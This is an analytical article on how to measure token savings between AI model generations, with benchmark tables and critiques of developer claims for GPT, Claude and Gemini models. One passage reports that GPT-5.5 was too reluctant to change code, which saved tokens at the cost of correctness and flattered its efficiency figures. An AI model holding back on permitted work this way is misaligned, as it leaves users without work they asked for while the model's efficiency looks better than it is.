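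A token count also depends on the rule that ends a run. McFadyen and colleagues tested two conditions. In one, the model got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the software ended the run at the first correct one. In the other, the model got no feedback and continued until it ran out of tokens or kept submitting equivalent answers. Without feedback, 34.5% of runs on TerminalBench, a test of work at the command line, used the whole 10 million tokens. Averaging the full length of those runs would partly measure how long each model continues after solving the task. The researchers therefore count tokens only up to the first correct answer. But a user without an answer key doesn't know when to stop, and this method gives full credit to a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most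 benchmarks.

Agents may also stop too soon. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes a test that allowed 10 hours for training a small language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. If an older model stops early, its score curve flattens at a level the model might have passed if it had kept working. The tester then overestimates the factor at any target near or above that level. Prompting both models to continue until the budget runs out would reduce the bias.

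An output limit can make a token count too low by ending a run before the model finishes. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it used its limit of 128,000 tokens on thinking and produced no image, while Fable 5.1 had managed the task. The drawing might have needed far more tokens, so recording 128,000 as the full requirement would understate what the newer model needs. The tester should say how many runs hit the limit and, where possible, repeat them with a higher one.

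### Solved runs and all runs

Like cost-of-pass, an average token count over all runs mixes token use with reliability. Suppose two models each use 1 million tokens when they succeed and reach the limit of 5 million when they fail. The old model succeeds half the time and averages 3 million tokens, while the new one succeeds 80% of the time and averages 1.8 million. That gives a factor of about 1.7, even though both models use the same number of tokens when they succeed. If failed runs instead ended before 1 million tokens, the average would make the new model look less efficient than the old one.

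Counting only solved runs removes the failures but introduces a selection effect. Redwood Research expects the computation a model needs to grow roughly in line with the size of the task, so a model that solves harder tasks will tend to have a higher average. Suppose the old model solves five easy tasks with 100,000 tokens each. The new model solves the same five with 50,000 each, and three harder ones with 500,000 each. Its average over solved tasks is about 219,000, which gives a factor of 0.46 and makes it look less than half as efficient as the old model. On the five tasks that both models solve, the factor is 2.

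Comparing the models on tasks that both can solve corrects this, and the results of McFadyen and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. Converted from logarithms, the reduction in output tokens from the oldest model to the newest on TerminalBench was about 1.5-fold on all the tasks within each model's reach and 1.6-fold on the shared ones, as the selection effect predicts. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, keeping only the shared tasks lowered it from about 4-fold to 2.5-fold. The shared challenges were the easy ones, and the newer models seem to have saved more on the hard ones. (The paper's appendix reads the sign of that term the other way, but its equation and the smaller saving on the easy tasks both support this reading.)

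Comparing token counts only on tasks that all the models can solve is fair for those tasks, but it can miss savings on others. The shared set may also be very small. Only 27 of the 71 hacking challenges and 4 of the 12 mathematics problems could be solved by all the models, and the researchers considered four too few to analyse.

### What a report must state

Few published results contain enough detail to check for these distortions. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report benchmark results, including developers' announcements, technical papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 57 gave no limit on the number of turns, and 34 did not say how many independent attempts the model made at each task. For a reader to check a token reduction factor, the report has to state at least:

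- the exact models, the target score, and the score each model reached at the token count used
- whether the tokenizers differ and, if so, the ratio between them on text like that in the test
- the tokens of each kind (fresh input, cache reads and writes, and output including hidden reasoning), and whether the totals include sub-agents and compaction
- each model's effort setting, even if it was the default
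- the harness, the token budget, the output limit per call, the compaction threshold and the stopping rule, including whether the model learned that an answer was correct
- the number of tasks and attempts, which runs entered the average, how many succeeded and how many hit a limit
- the factor on the tasks that both models solved, with the number of those tasks

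## The reductions that developers and public trackers have reported

Most reports of token reductions come from the company that made the newer model. The clearest is Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, which compares two models at the same score. OpenAI claimed reductions for two early-2026 models in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) and *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, but gave no figures. It also claimed a reduction for GPT-5.5 without giving a figure, according to *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), an analysis from the research company SemiAnalysis.

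The main outside source is Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on most new models and publishes their scores and token counts. The table below includes figures from two of its reports, *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) and *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Newer model | Older model | Benchmark | Scores, older → newer | Tokens, older → newer | Factor | Measured by | Equal scores? |
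|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort (Aug 2025) | GPT-4.1 | Intelligence Index | about 44 → 44 | more than 3.5M → 3.5M | above 1 | Artificial Analysis | roughly |
| GPT-5, high effort (Aug 2025) | o3 | Intelligence Index | about 67 → 68 | 50M → 82M | at least 0.61 | Artificial Analysis | no |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium effort (Nov 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | same score | 100 → 24 | 4.2 | Anthropic | yes |
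| Claude Opus 4.5, highest effort (Nov 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 4.3 points higher | 100 → 52 | at least 1.9 | Anthropic | no |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 2026) | GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-Bench Pro | 56.4% → 56.8% | "fewer" | above 1 | OpenAI | nearly |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | GPT-5.2 | not named | not given | "significantly fewer" | above 1 | OpenAI | unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp | newer higher | not given | at least 4.9 | Anthropic | no |
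| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | GPT-5.4 | several | newer higher | "less" | above 1 | OpenAI, according to Kan and colleagues | no |
| GPT-6 Astra, max effort (Sep 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | Coding Agent Index | 55 → 62 | 100 → 33 | at least 3 | Artificial Analysis | no |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | GDPval v2 | 6.2 points higher | 100 → 78 | at least 1.3 | OpenAI | no |

Where the source gives only a percentage or a fraction, the table sets the older model's tokens at 100. "At least" marks the rows where the newer model also scored higher, which makes the factor a lower bound. Only the medium-effort Opus 4.5 row gives a factor at exactly equal scores.

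### GPT-5 used more tokens than o3 and fewer than GPT-4.1

Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5 at all four of its effort settings on the eight tests that then made up its Intelligence Index, a composite score. At high effort, GPT-5 used 82 million tokens, 64% more than the 50 million that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 had used. This is the clearest increase in the table.

The increase doesn't prove that GPT-5 was less efficient, because GPT-5 scored 68 at high effort, slightly above o3. The ratio of 0.61 is therefore only a lower bound on the token reduction factor at o3's score, and it is too low to show whether GPT-5 would have needed more or fewer tokens than o3 to match that score. The fair comparison would use GPT-5 at medium effort, where it scored 67, which Artificial Analysis called close to o3. Artificial Analysis's written analysis doesn't give the token total at medium effort.

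At minimal effort, GPT-5 scored 44 with 3.5 million tokens. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that does no hidden reasoning, used substantially more tokens to reach about the same score. A model without hidden reasoning can still work through a problem in its visible answer, where every step counts as output. GPT-5 does very little reasoning at minimal effort, so most of its tokens are probably answer text too, and it evidently needed less of that text to reach a similar score.

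The two results come from GPT-5 at different effort settings. GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at high effort as at minimal effort and scored 24 points higher, an average gain of a little over five points per doubling. But the gains were very uneven, and the last step, from medium to high effort, added only one point. A customer who replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 at minimal effort would have saved tokens, while one who replaced o3 with GPT-5 at high effort would have used more tokens for a small improvement.

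### Totals from different versions of the index

Artificial Analysis's token totals for successive models don't show a reliable trend, because the company keeps changing the tests in its index. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 70 on the index when it came out, while AIgazine's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks #2 in AI Index with 51 points* gives 53 for its successor, Opus 4.6. The score fell because Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index in January 2026, between the two releases, not because Opus 4.6 was a worse model.

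In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, with new tests of coding and scientific research. Of the eight tests that GPT-5 took in August 2025, only Humanity's Last Exam remains, in revised form. GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 53 on the version in use in early September and 57 on version 5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a total of 54.3 million tokens for the run that scored 57. GPT-5's total of 82 million is 1.5 times as large, but the two models answered almost entirely different questions, so this ratio isn't a token reduction factor.

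A model's score on the same test can also change between reports. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents. Five days later, it gave the model 31%. Two models with equal scores in one report may therefore be a point or two apart in the next.

A model's token total on the index can be compared only with totals from the same version of the index. For example, AIgazine reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used roughly 74 million output tokens, but this can't be compared with a total for Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. Like GPT-5, Opus 4.6 used more tokens on the index than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Such increases are unsurprising when the company runs each model at or near its highest effort setting, because a new model may have a setting at which it reasons for longer than its predecessor could.

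### The Opus 4.5 case

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 together with the effort setting, and demonstrated the setting by comparing the model with Sonnet 4.5. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens.

At its highest effort level, Opus 4.5 scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 and used 48% fewer tokens. TechInformed reports that Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. If that score comes from the same run, Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.6%.

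Together, the two results give an estimate of part of Opus 4.5's own score curve. Going from medium to the highest effort raised its token use from 24 to 52, a factor of about 2.2, and its score by 4.3 points, or nearly four points per doubling. Opus 4.5 was still improving at a good rate above Sonnet 4.5's best score, so a user could choose how much of the token saving to give up for a higher score.

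The main problem with the 4.2 figure is that Opus and Sonnet are different sizes of model. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, and a larger model may need less written reasoning to solve the same bug even if both are from the same generation. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a newer generation with the effect of a larger model. Comparing Opus 4.5 with the previous Opus would be a better measure of the reduction between generations, but Anthropic says only that Opus 4.5 needs "dramatically fewer tokens" than earlier models for results that are at least about as good.

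Anthropic's announcement also quotes customers who tried Opus 4.5 early. One reported that it halved token usage, and another that it passed more tests with up to 65% fewer tokens. These reductions would be factors of 2 and at most 2.9, both smaller than 4.2, but the customers ran their own tasks and didn't all compare it with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so even these reductions are probably larger than most customers would see.

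Sonnet 4.5's best score may also lie on a plateau, which would inflate the factor. If Sonnet 4.5 could have come within a point of its best score with half the tokens, the factor at that lower target could have been as low as 2.1. Whether its curve was that flat is unknown.

The 76% also refers only to output tokens. The saving in total tokens could be larger or smaller, depending partly on whether Opus 4.5 took fewer steps. One quoted customer, who tested the model with a coding agent called Junie, reported fewer steps.

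Even with these reservations, the Opus 4.5 comparison is better than almost anything else in the table because it specifies the benchmark and the effort setting and holds the score equal. It is reasonable evidence that moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 saved a large share of the output tokens on this kind of programming task, but it doesn't show that one generation of progress cuts token use by a factor of 4.

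### OpenAI's models from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.3-Codex also scored nearly the same as its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark in four languages, with 56.8% against 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the new model achieved its results with "fewer tokens than any prior model". That claim follows a sentence about Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the score rose from 64.0% to 77.3%, so it isn't clear whether the saving applies to one benchmark or both.

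Circulating figures of 44,000 tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and 92,000 for its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro would give a reduction by a factor of about 2.1. The table leaves them out because OpenAI's text does not contain them.

Two similar claims about Anthropic's models also remain unconfirmed: that Opus 4.8 used about 35% fewer tokens than Opus 4.7, and that Opus 5 used 17% fewer than Opus 4.8. The implied factors of about 1.5 and 1.2 are plausible, but nobody can check them without a benchmark, an effort setting and a pair of scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* instead claims greatly improved performance over Opus 4.8 at the same cost. That is a vertical gap between the curves, and it doesn't show how many tokens Opus 5 needs to match Opus 4.8's score.

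OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.4 used "significantly fewer tokens" than GPT-5.2 but didn't name a benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 with fewer tokens, according to the model card that Kan and colleagues describe. But one of SemiAnalysis's engineers found GPT-5.5 too reluctant to change code. Kan and colleagues accept that this reluctance improves token efficiency but say it makes the model less correct. A model can use fewer tokens by doing less of the job, and this will look like an efficiency gain on a benchmark that doesn't test the missing part.

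OpenAI gave no token comparison for its next release, GPT-5.6. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to get more work out of each token, but its comparisons are in price and cost. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of the family, performs as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, which could be true even if Terra used more tokens.

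### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The largest reduction reported by an outside tester is GPT-6 Astra's. On Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which combines three programming tests, Astra scored 62 at max effort and used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 55. Astra therefore needs at most a third of Sol's tokens to match Sol's score.

The average of 62 includes one test, DeepSWE, on which GPT-6 Astra got 68% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 72%. The lower bound of 3 doesn't hold for that test, because GPT-6 Astra didn't reach Sol's score in the reported run. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 56% against 37%, and moderately ahead on a test of answering questions about code.

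Artificial Analysis's cost figures allow a rough check on the token count. GPT-6 Astra's prices were 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol for every kind of token, yet a task on the Coding Agent Index cost only about 15% more. If each token counts in proportion to its price, token use fell to

1.15 / 2.5 = 0.46

of the old amount, a factor of about 2.2. The plain count fell further, by a factor of 3, so the reduction must have been greatest among the cheap tokens. Those are mostly cached input, which an agent rereads at every step. GPT-6 Astra probably finished its tasks in fewer steps.

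The same calculation gives a smaller reduction on the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and cost about 60% more per task, so its price-weighted token use fell to 0.64 of Sol's, a factor of about 1.6. The models and the tester were the same in both cases, so changing the set of tasks was enough to lower the factor from 2.2 to 1.6.

On another test, GDPval-AA, which is Artificial Analysis's version of a benchmark of professional work, GPT-6 Astra seems to have taken too few turns. It took 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its Elo rating fell by about 45 points. Artificial Analysis reports both facts but doesn't claim that the first caused the second. The drop matters for the table because a developer reporting only the number of turns could have presented this result as a gain in efficiency.

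Artificial Analysis also compared GPT-6 Astra with a rival developer's model, Claude Fable 5.1. Both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, but Fable 5.1 used 78,000 output tokens per task, 2.9 times as many as GPT-6 Astra's 27,000. Because the models come from different developers, this ratio does not measure a reduction between generations. Their tokenizers may also split the same text differently.

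The newest entry is GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026. OpenAI measured its 22% reduction in output tokens on an internal benchmark that outsiders can't rerun. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) confirms a general improvement of 5 points over GPT-6 Astra. It also finds that, except for Claude Fable 5.2, no other company's model now reaches a given score with fewer output tokens per task than OpenAI's models.

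Token use may have fallen by more than 22% on some other tasks. OpenAI reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in several steps, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much. Part of the saving came from price cuts of 20% for input and output and 60% for cached input. Even if the whole bill had been for cached input, the price cut alone would have lowered the cost only to 40% of what it was, so token use must have fallen by a factor of at least 1.2. If cached input made up very little of the bill, the factor must have been at least 2.4.

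### Which comparisons developers choose to publish

Kan and colleagues argue that conflicting incentives lead AI companies to publish some benchmark results and leave out others. A developer has even more choices when reporting token reductions than when reporting scores, because it can pick the benchmark, the older model, each model's effort setting, and whether to report tokens, money or time.

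Developers report these reductions in different units. Anthropic used output tokens for Opus 4.5 and cost for Opus 5, while OpenAI used time for GPT-6 Astra's use of computer programs. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* lists the new model at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 with roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7% with roughly 75 minutes. A model can finish sooner because it writes fewer tokens or because the developer's computers produce each token faster, and the times alone aren't enough to tell which.

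The same gap appears in other releases of November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that prices fell by 20% and that the models generate tokens up to 30% faster than their predecessors, but neither figure measures a reduction in tokens. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis reports a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task.

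The setting chosen for the other model can matter just as much. OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that OpenAI ran its own model at xhigh effort and compared it with Fable 5.2 at max. GPT-6.2 Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that a fallback model took over.

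The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls OpenAI's charts "somewhat selected" and this one the most extreme. He adds that on Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 leads only at max effort and ties with its rivals at 62 on xhigh. Max effort may therefore add little to Fable 5.2's score, and comparing against Fable 5.2 at that setting makes almost any competitor look efficient with tokens. A developer could make its new model look efficient in the same way by running its older model at max.

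Selection can inflate a factor even when every measurement is honest. Suppose a new model's true factor is 1.5 on each of ten benchmarks, and chance typically moves each measured factor up or down by a factor of 1.35. On a logarithmic scale, the largest of ten such results lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the best one will typically be around

1.5 × 1.35^1.54 ≈ 2.4

A developer that announced only this result would report a 58% reduction when the true reduction was 33%. If the benchmarks really differ, the factor of 2.4 may be correct for the announced benchmark, but it still overstates the reduction that a customer with other tasks should expect.

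The table is therefore good evidence that large reductions happen. Newer models have matched or beaten older ones with fewer tokens in several releases, and an outside tester found a factor of at least 3 for GPT-6 Astra. But the table is poor evidence of the size of a typical reduction. Averaging its factors would overstate that size if developers published only their best results. Several factors are also lower bounds, which could make the average too low, and the table doesn't show which error is larger.

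A missing figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have published no token comparison for Fable 5.2 because there was no saving, or because a 20% price cut made a simpler headline. This is less of a problem with Artificial Analysis's totals, since the company publishes them whether or not they favor the new model. They provide the only increase in the table that has token counts. But Artificial Analysis mostly reports models at settings near the top of their range, where scores are rarely equal, so its totals can't replace a test that runs successive models under the same conditions and compares them at one target score.

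## What independent tests found when models were run under the same conditions

The best evidence on how token use changes from one release to the next comes from McFadyen and colleagues. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the same conditions. The oldest of these models came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026.

All six models used the same simple harness and prompts. They attempted 86 tasks from TerminalBench, 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, 12 from FrontierMath, 100 from the hard part of HealthBench and 100 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. Each attempt had a budget of 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, for a total of nearly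 24,000 attempts.

The researchers also used AISI's existing results on its 71 hacking challenges, with a budget of 50 million tokens and feedback in every run. The results cover ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). These models are less closely matched than the main six because they include the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Codex models, which OpenAI built for programming.

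### Separating token savings from better scores

McFadyen and colleagues separated reach, reliability and token use by fitting three regressions for each benchmark, all with the model's release date and the task's difficulty as predictors. The first predicts whether a model can solve a task at all, the second how often it solves a task within its reach, and the third how many output tokens a typical successful attempt takes.

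The token regression works with logarithms to base 10, and it measures release dates on a scale from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest. What the paper calls the effect of "generation" is therefore the change over the whole period, which is ten months for the main suite and twelve for the hacking challenges. It is not the change from one release to the next. If the coefficient is β, the token reduction factor over the period is

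R = 10^(−β)

On TerminalBench, β is −0.174, so the factor is 10^0.174, or about 1.5. The table below converts all the coefficients this way, with changes in reach and reliability given in percentage points for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Change in reach | Change in reliability | Token reduction factor, all tasks within reach | Factor on tasks that every model solved | Tasks that every model solved |
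|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | +48.8 | +21.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 27 of 71 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | +0.9* | 2.0 | 1.6 | 22 of 100 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 50 of 86 |
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | 1.5* | not calculated | 4 of 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 71 of 100 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | 0.9* | 1.1* | 39 of 100 |

An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant. HealthBench awards partial marks, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median.

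Newer models used significantly fewer output tokens on four of the six benchmarks. The paper's summary presents the other two results similarly, but they support different conclusions. On FrontierMath, the estimated saving is as large as on TerminalBench, but twelve problems are too few to distinguish it from no saving. Newer models may also have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training, which could shorten their solutions without any real gain in efficiency. On Humanity's Last Exam, which had 100 questions, the estimate is close to 1, which would mean no saving, so newer models probably saved few tokens there, if any.

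In another of the paper's regressions, which covered only attempts without feedback that eventually succeeded, the newest model needed about 45% fewer submissions than the oldest to reach the right answer. If output tokens per solved question stayed the same, newer models must have written nearly twice as much for each submission. This suggests that on Humanity's Last Exam they replaced a series of quick guesses with fewer, longer tries.

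No token saving becomes an increase when the comparison includes only tasks that every model solved. The significant factors in the main suite are between 1.2 and 2.0 for both the full and restricted sets of tasks.

These factors cover ten months, but successive models in each family came out about four months apart on average. The factor for a typical release is therefore about 1.2 on TerminalBench, 1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, 1.3 on HealthBench and 1.6 on the hacking challenges (1.4 on the shared tasks). All of these are far below the factor of 4.2 that Anthropic's figures imply for Opus 4.5. However, the regression assumes steady change, so it would spread a sudden jump by one model over the whole period.

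### How far to trust the factors

The regression has no term for the developer, which could distort the results by as much as the savings themselves. The oldest of the six models is Anthropic's and the newest is OpenAI's, so any lasting difference between the two families partly shows up as a difference between old and new. If OpenAI's models always wrote half as many tokens as Anthropic's on the same tasks, and neither family ever became more efficient, the regression would still give a factor of about 1.3 with these release dates. That would account for the entire saving on SWE-Bench Pro. If OpenAI's models wrote more tokens than Anthropic's, the true savings would be larger than the table shows. Different tokenizers alone could produce a lasting gap between the families.

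The significance tests are also too lenient. They treat a model's results on 70 tasks as nearly 70 separate pieces of evidence about release dates, but the main suite has only six release dates. One model near the end of the period that used unusually few tokens could produce a statistically significant saving. The large factor on the hacking challenges is somewhat more reliable because it is based on ten models.

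McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability and less from efficiency. Their argument is mostly about consistency: reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, while token use fell on four. The sizes are harder to compare, because one is in percentage points and the other is a ratio, but a score curve can convert between them. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. If this means percentage points, a model that needs 1.5 times fewer tokens gains about

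0.17 × 25 ≈ 4 points

at a fixed budget. That is only a rough guide, since the budget counts all tokens and the saving is in output tokens. But the newest model's reach on TerminalBench was about 25 points wider than the oldest's, so the conclusion looks right for that benchmark.

This does not hold for HealthBench, where the newest models scored hardly better than the oldest ones, even with the largest budget, but needed about half as many output tokens to reach the same standard. On FrontierMath, reach and reliability improved greatly, but there was no clear saving in tokens. The two benchmarks therefore give opposite impressions of how fast token requirements fall.

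### Tasks on which newer models do worse

Newer models can save tokens on average and still do worse than their predecessors on many tasks. AISI reports that this happens on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. It cites forthcoming work for this figure and doesn't say how much worse a result has to be to count.

Chance could explain a good part of the cases in which a newer model did worse on a task than its predecessor. Suppose the newer model solves a task 70% of the time and its predecessor solves it 50% of the time. If each makes five attempts, the newer model will still record fewer successes about 16% of the time. Real declines are still plausible, and they would matter to a customer whose work consisted of such tasks.

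AISI has promised a paper that breaks score curves down by task. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, appears to be that paper, as it covers the same subject and two of the researchers also worked on McFadyen's study. They found that successful attempts at any one task use similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success on that task rises within a fairly narrow range of budgets. The benchmark's curve looks smooth because this rise happens at different budgets for different tasks.

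A tester can't always replace one long attempt with several short ones. If a task usually takes 5 million tokens, ten attempts of 500,000 will nearly all stop too early. McFadyen and colleagues found that on TerminalBench, splitting a budget among ten attempts beat a single attempt only once the total reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can try an answer quickly, splitting was better once the total reached about 219,000 tokens.

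Jorgensen and colleagues also found that 20 runs, each capped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations apart. The full test ran each of 107 tasks five times with up to 50 million tokens per run, so it could use more than 1,300 times as many tokens. The smaller test would make controlled comparisons much cheaper. But detecting that two models differ is easier than measuring a token reduction factor, and the researchers found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would solve.

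### Opus 4.7 on OckBench

*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), since updated with 2026 models, reports the most striking reduction found by an outside tester. It has 100 problems in mathematics, 60 in programming and 40 in science. Each model answers each problem once, and the researchers count all its output tokens, including reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5% with an average of 28,582 tokens per problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.0% with 7,481, a reduction by a factor of 3.8.

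The difference in score amounts to three problems, so treating the scores as equal is reasonable. They are less equal within each subject, however.

| Subject | Opus 4.6 score | Opus 4.7 score | Opus 4.6 tokens | Opus 4.7 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 88.3% | 85.0% | 7,187 | 1,878 | 3.8 |
| Science | 70.0% | 85.0% | 27,217 | 6,076 | 4.5 |
| Mathematics | 88.0% | 81.0% | 41,964 | 11,406 | 3.7 |

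In science, Opus 4.7 used far fewer tokens and solved six more problems, a clear improvement even with so few problems. In mathematics, it solved seven fewer, scoring 81%. Opus 4.6 might also have scored 81% with much less reasoning, so part of Opus 4.7's token saving in mathematics may be due to its lower score.

The bigger doubt is whether the Claude models ran at comparable settings. Du and colleagues label OpenAI's models by effort level but give no level for Anthropic's. According to their full results, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 1,068 tokens and scored 44.0%. Token use would then have risen 27-fold from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and fallen almost fourfold from 4.6 to 4.7. Changes in the models alone could hardly have caused both swings. Opus 4.5 most likely ran with its extended reasoning switched off. If the testers left each Claude model at its default settings, the ratio of 3.8 reflects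 changes in those defaults as well as in efficiency.

OckBench's results for OpenAI allow a better comparison because they include several effort levels for each model. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 used more tokens than GPT-5.4 (an average of 4,692 against 3,177) but also scored higher (86.0% against 82.0%). At low effort, GPT-5.5 scored 75.0% with 1,603 tokens. Interpolating between these two GPT-5.5 results on a logarithmic axis gives about 3,200 tokens for a score of 82%, almost exactly what GPT-5.4 used, so the factor at that score is 1.0. At 78%, GPT-5.4's score at low effort, the factor is about 1.4.

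Neither factor is precise. With 200 problems, each score has a standard error of nearly three points, and at least one of the token counts looks wrong, since GPT-5.4 supposedly averaged 659 tokens on mathematics at high effort and 4,646 at low effort. Du and colleagues leave failed calls out of their token averages, which may have removed the longest answers. Still, the result depends on the method, since matching the effort labels suggests that GPT-5.5 needs about 50% more tokens, while matching the scores suggests that it needs about the same number or fewer.

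The choice of problems also inflates OckBench's ratios. To reveal differences between models, Du and colleagues selected the problems from a larger pool on which token use varied most. A customer's ordinary questions would probably show smaller ratios. The workshop version of *OckBench* (2025) selected problems in a similar way and still found almost no change in token use in two other upgrades. On mathematics, o3 averaged 3,514 tokens and scored 69.5%, while GPT-5 averaged 3,642 and scored 78%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 6,400 tokens and scored 83%, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 6,200 and scored 88%.

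### Sonnet 5 at its default setting

A newer model can also use many more tokens than its predecessor. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The 150 runs covered only 15 tasks, because each model did each task five times. In twelve tasks, the model had to produce a software design on Microsoft's cloud platform, and in the other three it had to upgrade an existing project to a newer version of a toolkit. Sonnet 5 used 12 times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 on the design tasks, comparing medians, and 10 times as many on the upgrades.

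The extra tokens didn't reliably improve the work. Microsoft first checked whether the model had attempted the right task. On the design tasks, both models passed this check 75% of the time, but Sonnet 5 then scored lower on quality, at 78% compared with 90% for Sonnet 4.6. On the upgrades, Sonnet 5 passed the first check in every run, and Sonnet 4.6 passed it in 60% of runs. Neither model got the project's configuration right, because the documentation they relied on left out several necessary steps.

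Sonnet 5's token use also varied widely between runs. On one design task, it used 16,000 tokens in one run and 6.6 million in another, with the same prompt. Each task was run five times, so a different result in one or two runs could change the median a lot.

The increase in token use looks much smaller when estimated from costs than when counted directly. Sonnet 5's prices were a third lower than Sonnet 4.6's for every kind of token, and its average design run cost 12% less, so its price-weighted token use must have risen by a factor of about 1.3. The same calculation gives a factor of about 5.5 for the upgrades. Part of the gap between the two measures arises because Microsoft reports median token counts but average costs. The rest probably comes from cheap cached input. Output tokens may have risen far less than 12-fold.

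Microsoft's author explains in a comment under the article that both models ran at their default reasoning level. The test therefore fairly represents an upgrade in which a customer switches models and keeps the default settings. But it is a poor measure of the token reduction factor, because Sonnet 5 might have matched Sonnet 4.6 at a lower setting with far fewer tokens.

None of these results contradicts the controlled study by McFadyen and colleagues, which did not test Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 5. That study capped reasoning at the same level for every model and counted output tokens only in successful attempts. Du and colleagues counted output tokens in both right and wrong answers, on problems chosen for their variation. Microsoft's figures cover all tokens in all runs, and most of those tokens were probably reread text. A model that explores more before settling on an answer could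 easily look somewhat better by McFadyen's method and ten times worse by Microsoft's.

### Do better models shift the curve or extend it?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research plots the length of task a model can do against the cost of running it, with both axes logarithmic. On the steep part of the curve, a task twice as long costs about twice as much, as it would with a human worker. Beyond that part, each further gain costs much more. Greenblatt predicts that better models shift the curve slightly to the left and extend its steep part. He illustrated the idea with made-up data, but others have since published enough real data to test it.

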